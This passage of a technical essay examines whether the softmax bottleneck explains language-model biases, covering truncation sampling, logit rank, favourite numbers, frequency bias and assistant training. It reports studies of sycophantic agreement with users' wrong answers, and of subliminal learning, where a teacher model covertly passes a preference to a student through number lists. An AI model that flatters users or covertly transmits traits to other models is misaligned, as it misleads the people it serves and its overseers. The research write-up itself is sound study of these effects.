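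### What stays the same between training runs

Izzo used PolyPythias to see how much of the gap remains after retraining. These Pythia models share an architecture and a corpus but differ in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

Two training runs of the 70-million-parameter model differed from each other more, on average, than a run differed from the observed frequencies. At the two larger sizes compared, the runs were closer to each other than to the observed frequencies. Runs of the larger models therefore produce similar distributions that differ from the observed one, and chance in training accounts for less of that difference.

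This agreement does not identify a cause, because two runs with the same architecture share an attention mechanism and training text as well as the width of their last layer. They would agree even if neither had a fault, because both would correctly avoid fitting the noise in contexts that occur once or twice. Repeating the comparison on only frequent contexts would exclude most of these cases.

### A tail that is right in total

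The comparison by Garcés Arias and colleagues described earlier is a weaker check that needs only human-written text. Top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.8% of writers' tokens and 8% of the model's probability. It excluded less than 10% of the probability because the last token it admits usually carries the total past the threshold. The two percentages were also close at much stricter cut-offs. Top-p at 0.6 excluded 29.6% of writers' tokens and 28% of the probability, and top-k with k = 10 excluded 18.8% and 18%.

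The older study *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) reached a less favourable result when it tested whether the correct word falls within the top-p set with probability p. This did not hold for OPT, a family of open models, and larger models were moderately worse. The test compares writers' choices with the nominal p, while Garcés Arias and colleagues compare them with the probability that the set actually contains. In their data, the top-p set at 0.9 contained 91.2% of writers' tokens, which is slightly more than the nominal 90% but slightly less than the set's actual probability.

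A match between totals is easier to achieve than it seems. At the optimum for W, as an earlier section showed, the errors for every token i satisfy Σ_c f_c (p̂ᵢ(c) − p*ᵢ(c)) h_c = 0. Taking the dot product with wᵢ and adding up over all tokens gives

Σ_c f_c Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ(c) − p*ᵢ(c)) (wᵢ · h_c) = 0

After training, the tokens that the model would sample have the same average logit as the tokens that really occur. If the model gave the whole tail too much probability in every context, the average logit of its samples would be too low, and training could correct this by slightly lengthening all the output vectors. A well-trained model should therefore get the overall probability of the tail about right, with or without a bottleneck.

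Dividing that weight among individual tokens is much harder. By the Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, the total probability of everything that has not occurred in N observations is about N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of items that have occurred exactly once. For example, if a context occurs 1,000 times in the training data and 60 tokens follow it exactly once, about 6% of future continuations will be tokens that have never followed it before. The estimate is reliable as a total, but we can't tell from it which tokens these will be.

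In web text, such unseen events account for much of the probability. LeBrun and colleagues applied the estimate to strings of three or more tokens and found that, even after more than 10 million strings, there was a substantial chance that the next would be new. According to Cao and colleagues, this is because a larger sample always brings in new rare items. A model can therefore learn how much probability to reserve for unseen continuations long before it can learn which ones should receive it. It has to estimate this from similar contexts, and some of the reserved probability will go to unsuitable tokens.

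Errors can also cancel between contexts. If the tail should have 8% of the probability in one context and 4% in another, and the model gives it 10% and 2%, the average is still correct at 6%. In the Java example, the model's distribution is too wide, and contexts where it is too narrow could offset that error in the average.

Two of the three text collections that Garcés Arias and colleagues used, BookCorpus and WikiText, were probably in the models' training data. The models may therefore assign higher probabilities to the writers' tokens than they would in new text, so the true exclusion rates could be higher.

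### What truncation costs when it cannot tell good tokens from bad

If the total is right, every cut-off that removes unsuitable tokens also removes about as much suitable probability as the whole tail contains. Top-p at 0.9 excludes a writer's next token 8.8% of the time. If positions are independent, the chance that it excludes none of the tokens in a 200-token passage is about one in 100 million. For epsilon sampling at 0.0003, which excludes 4.2%, the chance is about one in 5,000. The real chances are higher because exclusions tend to cluster, but truncated sampling still cannot produce most of what people write.

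The loss is detectable in the output. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish human from generated text by its predictability and variety of wording. They scored the classifiers by the chance of ranking a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. For top-p sampling, the score fell from 0.978 to 0.935 as they raised p from 0.6 to 0.95.

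They then generated text with rules that exclude fewer human tokens. For Qwen2-7B, epsilon sampling at 0.0003 lowered the score by about 0.14 compared with top-p at 0.9. For GPT2-XL, the effect depended on the classifier, and the same rule slightly raised the score with one classifier. A lower score does not mean better writing, since incoherent text can also have varied wording. In a separate set of 300 human ratings, quality had almost no correlation with how machine-like the classifier rated a text.

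### Low rank across histories and futures

The rank limit concerns one prediction at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a much larger table of logits. Each row is a history, such as a prompt, and each column pairs a possible future text f with a token z. The entry is the logit of z after the history followed by f, minus the average logit in that position. A complete row contains everything needed to generate text from that history, token by token.

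The rank limit on a single step does not usefully limit the rank of this table. In a model with d = 1, the logits in any context are a single number times a fixed vector, so the next-token table has rank 1. But that number depends on the history and the future together, and it can take an unrelated value for every pair. A table of these numbers, with histories as rows and futures as columns, can therefore have full rank.

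In real models, the larger table is still close to a low-rank table. Golowich and colleagues built tables for models from several families, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and keeping only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. The singular values roughly followed a power law, and for OLMo-7B the i-th value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.54. The sum of the squared singular values converges only if the exponent is above one half. In that case, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the table grows, whereas with an exponent below one half the required rank grows in proportion to the table.

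OLMo-7B is just above the threshold, so the approximation improves slowly with rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports that the measured average error for the smaller OLMo2-1B falls roughly as rank to the power −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore removes only about 37% of the error, and halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank.

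Training creates this structure. An untrained OLMo-1B had an exponent of about 0.37, which is below the threshold. The low-rank approximation improved sharply early in training, then got slightly worse. The single-step limit follows from the shape of W, so it applies equally before and after training.

A generation experiment by Golowich and colleagues shows the practical difference between the two tables. They expressed the logits for one prompt as a weighted sum of the logits for 40,000 other prompts, then generated a continuation by applying the same weights at every step, without giving the model the original prompt. The continuations were coherent and fitted the prompt when the weights were chosen using many possible futures, but when only the next-token table was used, the first token was good and the text soon deteriorated.

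These results come from comparing a model with a simpler version of itself, so they cannot show where the model departs from real text. If the log-probabilities of real text had exactly the same low-rank structure, a wide enough softmax layer would have no rank problem. The next-token table is the part of the larger table in which the future is empty, so its rank cannot be higher than the larger table's. But every entry that Golowich and colleagues measured came from a trained model, so the next-token part of their table would have a low rank whatever the rank for real text.

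## Which biases the last layer can explain and which it cannot

Researchers have reported many biases in language models, from favourite numbers to consistent attitudes, and have attributed a few of them to the softmax bottleneck. The theory in the earlier sections implies that an error caused by the bottleneck should have four features, which anyone with the model's weights and a sample of its training text can check for.

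### Four marks of a bottleneck error

| Mark | Why a bottleneck error has it | How to check an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Width: the error shrinks when d or the rank of the last layer grows | A wider layer can produce more distributions | Train one network with output layers of different rank and compare the probability each version gives to unsuitable tokens |
| Geometry: the error falls on tokens whose output vectors are linearly related to those of suitable tokens | These relations tie the tokens' probabilities together | Test whether suitable tokens' vectors combine to give the overrated token's vector more closely than they do for random tokens of similar frequency |
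| Balance: Wᵀ(p* − p̂) is close to zero | Training has removed every error that a different hidden state could remove | Count what follows a frequent context and compare the counts with the model's probabilities |
| Spread: contexts with few likely continuations have little error | The layer has more than enough freedom to fit a few tokens | Group frequent contexts by the entropy of their observed continuations |

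The width of the hidden state and the spread of the next-token distribution are, by themselves, weak evidence that the last layer causes a bias. Larger models in a family have longer hidden states, but they also have more layers and compute better hidden states. Contexts with many continuations are hard for any model with limited training, so the link Izzo found between entropy and error does not show that the last layer is the cause. The last layer can also cause an error when only two tokens are plausible, if their vectors are opposite corners of a parallelogram.

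Balance limits which tokens a pure bottleneck error can involve. Write eᵢ = p*ᵢ − p̂ᵢ for the error on token i. The errors add up to zero because both distributions add up to 1, and balance means that Σ eᵢwᵢ = 0. If only tokens with affinely independent output vectors can have errors, these two equations make every error zero. A pure bottleneck error must therefore involve at least d + 2 tokens, unless a smaller group of tokens has affinely dependent output vectors.

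Checking balance requires a context that occurs often, because p* is estimated from counts. With n occurrences, counting noise alone can make Wᵀ(p* − p̂) up to about 1/√n as long as a typical output vector, or 1% as long for 10,000 occurrences. Randomly shuffling the errors among tokens gives a baseline for the vector's length without balance. Models that normalise the hidden state cannot freely adjust its length, so balance can fail along one direction even after ideal training.

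A related check is to hold W fixed and find the hidden state that best fits the counts, which is a convex problem with d unknowns. Any error that remains comes from the last layer, and the rest comes from the earlier layers or from training. Izzo's fit was similar but also let W change, so it could not show how much error a trained W causes.

### Owls, numbers and shared output directions

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference to another model through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model, which started as a copy of the same model, on those lists, and it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

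Later that year, Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, offered an explanation based on the softmax bottleneck. The hidden state has too few dimensions to give every token its own direction, so some unrelated tokens share directions. Raising the probability of "owl" then also raises that of certain numbers, such as "087". Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. An owl-loving teacher writes these numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same becomes more likely to say "owl".

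Most of their tests used the assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- They told the model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers with the highest probability as an answer.
- They then reversed the test. When they told the model to love the number 087, "owl" rose from 1% to one of the five most likely answers. With the number 23, "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas the original training method had worked for 7.
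- In the lists that Cloud and colleagues had used for training, the numbers linked to an animal were usually more common in that animal's lists than in the others.
- In GPT-4.1 nano, they generated the lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%. This cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to carry part of the signal, but not all of it.

None of these tests examines the output vectors. Readers of the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* raised this objection and suggested computing the similarity between the vectors for "owl" and "087". One reader added that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a shortage of dimensions forces very little overlap between them.

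A rough calculation supports this reader. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a hidden size of 4,096, two random output vectors would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, and the largest similarity between "owl" and any of 1,110 number tokens would be about 0.05. Even an overlap this small could have a detectable effect on a large dataset. If the teacher's preference moved the hidden state along the vector for "owl" far enough to raise its logit by 10, the logit of a number with a similarity of 0.05 would rise by 0.5, and its probability relative to an unaffected number would rise by about 65%. But the layer can also raise "owl" without raising the numbers. "Owl" and the 1,110 numbers make 1,111 tokens, far fewer than d + 1, so the layer can set the ratios between them freely unless training has arranged their vectors in a special way.

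Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how strongly the similarity between a number's output vector and an animal's correlates with the animal's score when the prompt tells the model to love that number. Across 18 animals, the average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 assistant and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so similarity accounts for only about 4% and 1% of the variation in scores.

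The correlation is lower in the larger model, which fits the expectation that a wider hidden state reduces distortion from the softmax bottleneck. The larger model's hidden state is twice as long, and both models have the same vocabulary. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the link between animals and numbers in their behaviour did not clearly weaken in the larger one.

Velmurugan also copied the hidden state at the answer position from one number prompt into another, halfway through the network. In the larger model, the animal scores then mostly followed the copied state, so the number's influence on the answer was already present well before the last layer.

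Two small Qwen3 models showed no positive correlation between animals and numbers. Like Qwen2.5, these models split numbers into separate digits, so a number such as "087" has no output vector of its own. The simplest version of the entanglement account therefore cannot apply to any of these models.

An exploratory LessWrong post, *Was it owl a dream*, also failed to find entanglement. In Llama 3.2 1B, the animal's logit rose from layer to layer, while the logits of the supposedly entangled numbers stayed nearly flat. For a given animal, the logits of all numbers also tended to shift together, which makes no number more likely relative to the others. The few numbers that stood out may have done so by chance. The author spent one night on the work and does not consider the results conclusive.

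Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can still learn a preference for a token removed from the training signal through other tokens with similar output vectors.

### What the student learns from the numbers

Prompting experiments don't show how the student acquires the preference during training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the preference to a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction.

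When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference almost disappeared from the student. Across 16 animals, students learned to prefer those whose steering vectors worked well on the original model. Blank and colleagues also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the preference still passes to the student when training uses only numbers that are not entangled.

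Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found most of the effect in the student's early layers. They also varied how the teacher sampled its numbers. The preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose the most likely token. Those lists of numbers contain no tokens from the tail, so leaked tail probability cannot have carried the signal. The preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures, so less likely tokens may have contributed.

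If a fixed overlap in W caused the transfer, we would expect the training method to matter less than it does. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small low-rank additions to them. Nief and colleagues reported that subliminal learning peaked at a middle LoRA rank and vanished when they trained all weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this result by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. The effect then declined steadily as the rank rose. After training on the same 25,800 lists, a student with rank-1 additions named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all weights trained. The LoRA students did not change W. Every student began with the same output vectors, so overlaps between these vectors cannot explain the difference between 3% and 87%.

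Results from base models are more favourable to token coupling. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. The new lists kept 40–92% of the effect in three versions of Pythia-160M and 5–36% in four OLMo models with a billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers between responses removed most of the effect in assistants.

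The frequency of individual numbers can therefore transmit much of the preference, at least in a small model. Zur and colleagues' account requires this, but it is also consistent with a steering vector, which can change number frequencies even if the output vectors for numbers and animals don't overlap. Nobody seems to have checked the balance mark for these predictions. Overlapping output vectors may contribute to subliminal learning in some models, but the evidence suggests that it happens mainly through changes inside the network.

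### Favourite numbers

A chatbot asked for a random number from 1 to 10 will usually say 7. The rank limit does not force this bias. Ten numbers are far fewer than d + 1 tokens, so the layer can give them equal probability unless their output vectors are arranged in a special way. The layer must also keep every other token unlikely, but ordinary text often calls for a number, so training probably makes this easy.

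The balance mark, Wᵀ(p* − p̂) = 0, leads to the same conclusion. If the ten digits have affinely independent output vectors, an error that only moves probability between digits cannot satisfy this equation, and a different hidden state would remove the error. The vectors are affinely independent if the nine differences between one digit's vector and the others have rank nine, which a single computation can check.

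*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) provides direct evidence that ordinary softmax layers can produce nearly uniform distributions over numbers. Ansari calculated each model's distribution without sampling error by adding up the probabilities of the usual ways to write each number and then end the answer. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base model OLMo-2-7B had a total variation distance of 0.063 from a uniform distribution, and three other base models were within about 0.11.

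The distance grew in all 15 pairs of base and assistant models that Ansari compared. Sampling with top-p at 0.95 added a median of only 0.035, so the decoding method is not the main cause either. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that preferences for certain numbers persist even at very high temperatures. Such persistence also does not require a structural limit, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio between two probabilities. A number that was 10,000 times as likely as another is still 100 times as likely.

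Training text is a more plausible source of the bias, because people favour some numbers over others. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. A base model that assigns 7 a higher probability might be predicting human answers correctly. The uneven distribution would be a distortion only if the model were supposed to choose each digit with equal probability.

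A different digit bias appears when models calculate. *Benford's Curse* (2025) used seven kinds of numerical problem in which every digit was equally common in the correct answers, but Mistral-7B wrote small digits too often. The study examines whether this bias comes from real-world numbers, which more often start with small digits. By Benford's law, numbers in many natural datasets start with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 less than 5% of the time. Again only ten tokens are involved, so the last layer has ample capacity to correct the bias.

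### Frequent words

Models can also favour words that are common in text as a whole over words that suit the context. Several studies have found that the output layer stores word frequency in a simple form, so it seems a likely source of this bias.

*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) starts from output layers that add a bias term bᵢ to each token's logit. The probability is then proportional to exp(wᵢ · h) × exp(bᵢ), where only the first factor depends on the context. If bᵢ is the logarithm of the token's share of all text, the second factor reproduces the unigram distribution, which is the best possible prediction without any context.

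Many newer models have no such term, but they can store the same information in W. GPT-2 small adds a fixed vector to its hidden state just before the output matrix. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that this vector's dot product with each output vector correlates well with word frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that output probabilities follow a common direction in the output vectors. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) locates the unigram distribution in a single direction of W and suggests that the softmax bottleneck makes this compact encoding natural.

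The compactness also makes a general frequency bias easy to correct. Suppose that for some direction u, the dot product wᵢ · u equals log fᵢ, where fᵢ is the overall frequency of token i. Adding 0.1u to the hidden state multiplies each token's probability by fᵢ^0.1, before rescaling. If "the" is 5,000 times as frequent as "piano", this multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.3. Subtracting 0.1u reverses the change for the whole vocabulary.

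Taking the dot product of the balance condition with u gives

Σᵢ p̂ᵢ log fᵢ = Σᵢ p*ᵢ log fᵢ

An ideally trained model therefore predicts tokens with the right average log-frequency in every context. If a model's predictions in some context are skewed toward common words overall, the cause is a wrong hidden state, not the rank limit. It also follows from the earlier section's condition on W that a layer with a bias term gives each token the right total probability over the whole training text.

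The bottleneck can still distort probabilities without changing these averages. For example, it could give too much probability to some very common and some very rare words, and too little to those in between.

Two other causes probably matter more. A network that cannot use the context does best by predicting overall token frequencies, whatever the rank of its last layer. Truncation then makes the generated text even more ordinary, because it mostly discards content words.

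### Narrower answers after assistant training

Assistant training can turn a nearly even distribution into a nearly certain answer. These are some of Ansari's results for a random number from 1 to 30, where the maximum possible distance from a uniform distribution is 0.967:

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, assistant | Most likely number, base | Most likely number, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
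| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |

Assistant training changes neither the vocabulary size nor the hidden size, so the rank limit stays the same and cannot by itself explain the change in predictions. The change is also in the wrong direction for a bottleneck error, because an ideally trained model with a bottleneck spreads probability at least as widely as its target, while these assistants concentrate it far more than the request calls for.

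Training might still rearrange the output vectors within the same limit. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared the 30 largest singular directions of W before and after assistant training. In Gemma-2-2B they were practically identical. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions changed from favouring punctuation and brackets in the base model to favouring words from various languages in the assistant. Assistant training therefore does not always leave W unchanged.

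Ansari also tested Gemma-2-2B. Its distance from uniform rose from 0.106 to 0.542, although the largest directions of its output matrix hardly changed. This suggests that the narrowing came mainly from changes in the hidden states, but the evidence is limited. The assistant gave a bare number only 2.6% of the time in the test format, so Ansari leaves this pair out of the main results, and Miyashita examined only 30 of 2,304 directions.

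Another comparison points to the network below the last layer. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar on ordinary web text but differed in the later layers on instructions. W is the same matrix for both kinds of text, so a change in W alone would not produce this difference.

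A model can start to behave like an assistant without any change to its weights, so a change in the output matrix can't be the cause. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B chooses the answer suggested by a cue in the prompt. Adding eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 0.22 to 0.69. In another test, adding a single direction to the base model's activations at one early layer raised the rate to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a version trained as an assistant.

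*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a related overlap between the base and assistant versions of the same model in their attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The two versions shared seven of the ten early heads most involved in agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and nine of the ten late heads. Assistant training seems to make the model rely more on components that the base model already has.

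### Attitudes that run through whole texts

Some biases are harder to trace to a particular token. For example, a base model's essays, stories and answers to differently worded questions might all be more favourable to technology than its training text is. The wording would differ each time, so for the last layer to cause this, errors involving different output vectors would all have to push the text toward the same opinion.

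Overlapping output vectors could produce some consistency within one text. If the model samples a wrong word, that word becomes part of the context, and the rest of the text may follow from it. But the wrong word would differ from one text to another. To explain an attitude that appears across thousands of separate texts, the bottleneck would have to distort the probabilities in the same direction each time.

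The condition on W makes this unlikely for a well-trained base model. With a bias term, the errors on each token cancel over the training text, so they also cancel for any group of tokens, such as words of praise. If the model overuses praise in some contexts, it must underuse praise in others. The errors need not cancel in text the model generates, because that text may contain a different mix of contexts.

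Studies of subliminal learning show how an attitude can spread through a model without the last layer causing it. Blank and colleagues made a model favour an animal across 50 differently worded questions by adding a single vector to the activations at one layer. Feng and colleagues also gave their student models tasks unrelated to animals, such as writing a short story, and counted how often the animal appeared. Many students gave "Qwen", the model's own name, as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. An overlap between the vectors for a few numbers and one animal name would not easily explain a preference that appears in stories but not in the direct answer.

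These students had extra training, so they don't show that base models have attitudes of their own. The findings on agreement come closer to showing this, because the relevant heads already exist in the base model. But a base model learns to continue text by many kinds of speaker, so a consistent tone may be a correct prediction of how a particular speaker would go on rather than a distortion.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve training the same network with output layers of different rank and asking each version the same questions about its attitudes.

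### Why the explanations are easy to confuse

A repeated bias can come from chance in training, from the architecture, or from something the model has learned about how a speaker behaves. Several changes to a model should affect these differently:

| Change | Random error | Bottleneck error | Learned character |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights and data order | Changes | Similar in size, but may affect other tokens | Stays |
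| Longer hidden state or higher-rank layer | No consistent change | Shrinks | Stays |
| Different training text | Changes unpredictably | Follows the new output vectors | Follows the new speakers |
| Same question in other words | Often changes | Depends on the tokens involved | Stays |

Chance and architecture can both contribute to the same bias. V exceeds d in every training run, but the starting weights and the order of the data may determine which unrelated tokens end up with overlapping vectors. Tang and colleagues measured how much the probability of the teacher's animal rose in students that preferred it more than any control did. The median rise was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same base model, 6 points when their base models differed only in the order of the training data, and 0.8 points when the base models also had different starting weights. A particular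 link between "owl" and a number may therefore be an accident of one training run, even if some links of this kind appear in every run.

The effects of the architecture are harder to distinguish from the model's character because models learn their output vectors from text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a bottleneck error tends to move probability between words with related meanings. This can look like a preference for a topic or a kind of person.

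A real preference also raises the probabilities of words with similar output vectors. If a model has learned a preference for cats, its hidden states will shift toward the output vector for "cat", and words with similar vectors, such as "kitten", will gain probability too. This would happen even with a full-rank layer, so finding that the favoured words have similar output vectors doesn't show whether the bias comes from the bottleneck or from a real preference.

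Comparing contexts can help distinguish a bias caused by the last layer from a learned preference for a word. In the earlier example, the parallelogram makes the model give "queen" too much probability when the true continuations are "king" and "woman", and too little when they are "queen" and "man". A learned preference for "queen" would raise its probability in both contexts.
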